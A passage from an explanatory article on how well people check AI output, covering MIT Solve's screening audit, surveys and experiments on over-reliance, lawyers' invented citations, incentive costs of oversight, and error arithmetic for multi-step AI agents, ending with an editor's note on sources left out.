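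Boussioux says in the interview that experts examined the AI's suggestions more critically than others did, looking for evidence to confirm or challenge them. They usually ended up agreeing with the AI, and using it did not speed up the evaluation. He gives no times, but we would expect no speedup if people still read the application and then read the AI's advice too.

### Saving time by reading less

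The tool that MIT Solve used in its 2025 competitions saved time in another way, by estimating how likely each application was to pass and sorting the applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff had to decide only on the "To Review" group. Most of the saving presumably came from the applications that nobody read at this stage rather than from faster checking.

MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that staff audited 80 of the applications that the AI had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. The AI had passed eight applications that staff would have failed, and failed two that they would have passed. On a second look, staff decided that the AI had been right about one of those two. The other was a mistake, though reviewers thought the project would not have reached the semi-final.

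An audit like this takes little time, since reviewing 80 applications at four minutes each takes just over five hours, but its results are imprecise. If MIT Solve picked the 80 at random, people might disagree with anywhere from about 7% to 22% of all the automatic decisions. One wrongful rejection in 80 is consistent with a true rate of nearly 7%, or almost 70 projects in every 1,000 automatic decisions. An organisation that worries mainly about losing good projects would do better to sample mostly rejections.

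The audit also found that when people and the AI both failed an application, people thought at least one of the AI's reasons was wrong 53% of the time. Staff who treated a wrong reason as a sign of a wrong verdict would therefore have reopened about half of the rejections that people agreed with. People judged 63% of the AI's written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

### What office workers report

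Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people in jobs ranging from social work to programming how they had used AI at work. The participants gave more than 900 examples and described how much critical thinking each had involved. *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that people who trusted the AI's accuracy described less critical thinking, while those who trusted it less described more when reviewing its output. The researchers also saw effort shift from doing tasks to overseeing them.

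One participant said they used AI to save time and "don't have much room to ponder over the result", according to Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025). They apparently already needed the saved time for other things.

The title of Al-Sibai's article overstates the survey's findings. People described the effort they put into particular tasks, so their answers cannot show whether they had lost any skill, how many minutes they spent checking, or whether they would have caught a mistake. Thinking less may also be reasonable when the task is routine and the AI is usually right. MIT Solve's figures cover hours of work but not how carefully anyone read.

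Self-confidence seems to work differently from confidence in the AI. Blanchard and colleagues note that in the same survey, people who were more confident in their own ability at the task reported more critical thinking. These people may have known better what to check. The survey cannot establish this, since people who like to think critically may also become more confident.

### Knowing about errors and checking anyway

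A June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues covers AI advisers that organisations provide, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's help tool. People usually use them to get something done, such as changing a booking, rather than to assess the AI. The review cites research showing that in ordinary cooperative conversation, people seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

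Blanchard and colleagues describe two things that might prompt a person to check an AI's answer. The first is a feature of the answer, such as a contradiction or a clash with what the person already knows, but a fluent wrong answer may have no such feature. The second is knowing that a certain kind of content, such as a legal citation or the terms of a refund policy, is often wrong or especially important. Researchers have hardly studied this second prompt, and none of the studies in the review compared different kinds of content.

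A general warning that AI makes mistakes does little to protect people from particular errors, partly because it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If 1 answer in 50 is wrong, checking all 50 would interrupt the task 50 times, and 49 of those checks would find no error. In one experiment in the review, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

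People don't always check an answer even when they doubt it. Another study in the review recorded 77 people as they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that sometimes gave plausible false information. The people who over-relied on it most tended to copy whole paragraphs and to skip reading the task properly at the start. They also accepted false information after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it least read the task carefully and moved through the text in smaller steps.

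Marketing can make this worse. A company that promotes its assistant as reliable encourages customers to treat the answers as already checked, even when there is a disclaimer under the chat window.

People sometimes have a reason not to look at an AI's explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. An AI marked some borrowers as riskier than others. Participants could see an explanation, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the AI, but they often chose not to. They skipped it most often when their bonus depended on whether the loan was repaid.

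In the maze experiment, by contrast, people accepted fewer wrong answers when right ones paid more. A path through the maze could only help participants earn the bonus, whereas the loan explanation could also give them a moral reason to reject a recommendation they expected to be profitable. Higher stakes probably lead to more checking when it serves the goal people are paid for, and may lead to less when it conflicts with that goal. This is a problem for the many companies that see explanations as a way to win trust. HBS AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* cites a figure that 85% of businesses consider transparency critical to gaining consumers' trust.

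### Lawyers and clinicians

Lawyers keep submitting court cases invented by AI, even though a lawyer can look a case up, which should make these errors among the easiest to find. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by 14 May 2026. These cases show that an easy check and a serious penalty don't always prevent such errors. The count doesn't measure how often lawyers skip the check, because filings that someone checked and corrected never reach the database.

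Courts have treated these mistakes as a professional's failure to check, not as a fault in the tool that excuses them. In a 2024 child custody case in British Columbia, a lawyer who had submitted citations invented by ChatGPT had to pay costs and audit all of their files, which was far more work than checking the citations would have been. Organisations can be held responsible too. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, a tribunal ruled against the airline, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

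In medicine, training seems to help people find errors. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts deferred to an AI's skin cancer diagnoses even when the diagnoses were wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the mistakes. The tutors in the earlier experiment on praise, however, were no better than online workers at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference may be that clinicians have seen many confirmed diagnoses and so have a firmer standard of their own to judge by.

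Better detection by experts does not guarantee a better overall result. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports disappointing results when the researcher Alex Moehring gave AI to radiologists and to people checking facts.

People without training can run into difficulty while they are still conversing with the model, before they have an answer to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual resources.

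### Paying people to look for rare errors

In the earlier illustrative cost model, checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. An employer who wants people to check anyway has to compensate them for the effort. Suppose a check takes effort worth £1 to an employee and always reveals an error if there is one. A bonus for each error found would have to be at least £5 when 20% of the answers are wrong, and at least £100 when 1% are wrong, because the employee would then make 100 checks on average to find one error.

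Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research that similarly concludes that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation might then delay using a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Choosing the less reliable AI can make sense if the better one's few errors are expensive and nobody is looking for them.

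The HBS AI Institute describes *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with recruiters that varied the quality of the AI's help. The institute concludes that the performance of people and AI together may not rise in proportion to the AI's accuracy.

### A day's work instead of one answer

An AI agent can now carry out a long series of steps, such as collecting figures, cleaning them, running an analysis and writing a report, before a person sees anything. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

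$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

About four in ten jobs contain at least one error, even though only one step in 100 is wrong. For 95% of the jobs to be error-free, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

Checking every step helps only as much as the checker's error detection rate allows. If a person finds a share $d$ of the wrong steps and corrects them, the chance of a job without errors becomes

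$$\bigl(1 - 0.01\,(1-d)\bigr)^{50}$$

The detection rates of 40% and 80% in this table are close to those of people who checked extracted data with AI explanations and with source passages, respectively.

| What the person does | Jobs without errors |
|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 61% |
| Checks 10 steps at random and finds every error in them | 67% |
| Checks all 50 steps and finds 40% of the errors | 74% |
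| Checks all 50 steps and finds 80% of the errors | 90% |

At two minutes per step, fully checking a 50-step job takes 100 minutes. There is an average of one error for every two jobs, so even a perfect checker needs 200 minutes to find each one. Few people are likely to keep that up without some pressure.

Checking a random sample of steps saves most of the checking time but does little for any single job, because 40 steps remain unread. Sampling works much better for estimating how often an AI makes mistakes across many separate cases, as in MIT Solve's audit. An organisation can use that estimate to decide whether the AI needs closer supervision, but errors outside the sample remain uncorrected.

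Errors in real projects are often not independent. If an agent uses the wrong exchange rate in step 5, every later step that depends on that rate will also be wrong. Suppose errors always come in groups of five, and 1% of steps are still wrong on average. Then only one job in ten contains a group, so 90% of jobs have no errors, compared with 61% when errors are independent. The 61% figure is therefore an illustration, not a prediction for any particular agent.

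How easily a person finds linked errors depends on how they check. Someone who compares ten random steps with the original sources has a 69% chance of finding at least one of five wrong ones. Someone who only checks whether each of the ten follows from the step before has a 20% chance, because they would have to pick step 5. The four later steps apply the wrong rate correctly, so they look fine. It makes sense to spend more checking time on the steps that many others depend on, and to check them before the agent continues. If a person finds the error at step 50 instead of step 5, they may have to redo most of the work rather than make one correction.

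Automatic tests can cover every step and take little human time. If tests catch 90% of the wrong steps in the original example and the agent repairs them, about 95% of the jobs will be free of errors. Tests can also make repeated attempts useful. An agent that succeeds 61% of the time would produce at least one correct version in three independent attempts about 94% of the time, and a reliable test of the finished result would identify it.

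Checking output with a test works only when someone can say in advance what a correct result looks like. People still have to make sure the test checks the right thing, just as they have to make sure a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches the actual hypothesis. An agent that has mistaken working days for calendar days may write a program with that error and then a test with the same error, which the program passes.

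A second AI that reviews the work has the same weakness if it relies on the same material. In *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*, Nour (2026) reports MIT research in which people's decisions got worse when they mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. Suppose a document makes a conclusion four times as likely to be true as false. Equally strong, independent evidence would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second opinion only restates the document, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, however many reviewers agree.

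Most of the experiments on explanations tested one short answer at a time, so their results may overstate how many errors people would catch in a long review. A person who has found 39 steps correct may read the fortieth less carefully, and the maze and biography experiments cannot show how much less. The advantage of clear, quick checks seems more likely to hold in a long review, since a reviewer with 50 steps has even more reason to skip slow checks.

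<!-- Note for the editor: I did not use S3, the working paper by Lane and colleagues. The researcher's note says that Harvard's page for it was refused with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and asks for a check on whether this copy may be used; I have seen no answer. The experiment is told from S6, S7, S9 and S18 instead, so its detailed design and error rates are missing. The pages also held no measured checking times for programmers, clinicians or lawyers, and nothing on checking agents' output; the agent calculations are my own illustrations. -->
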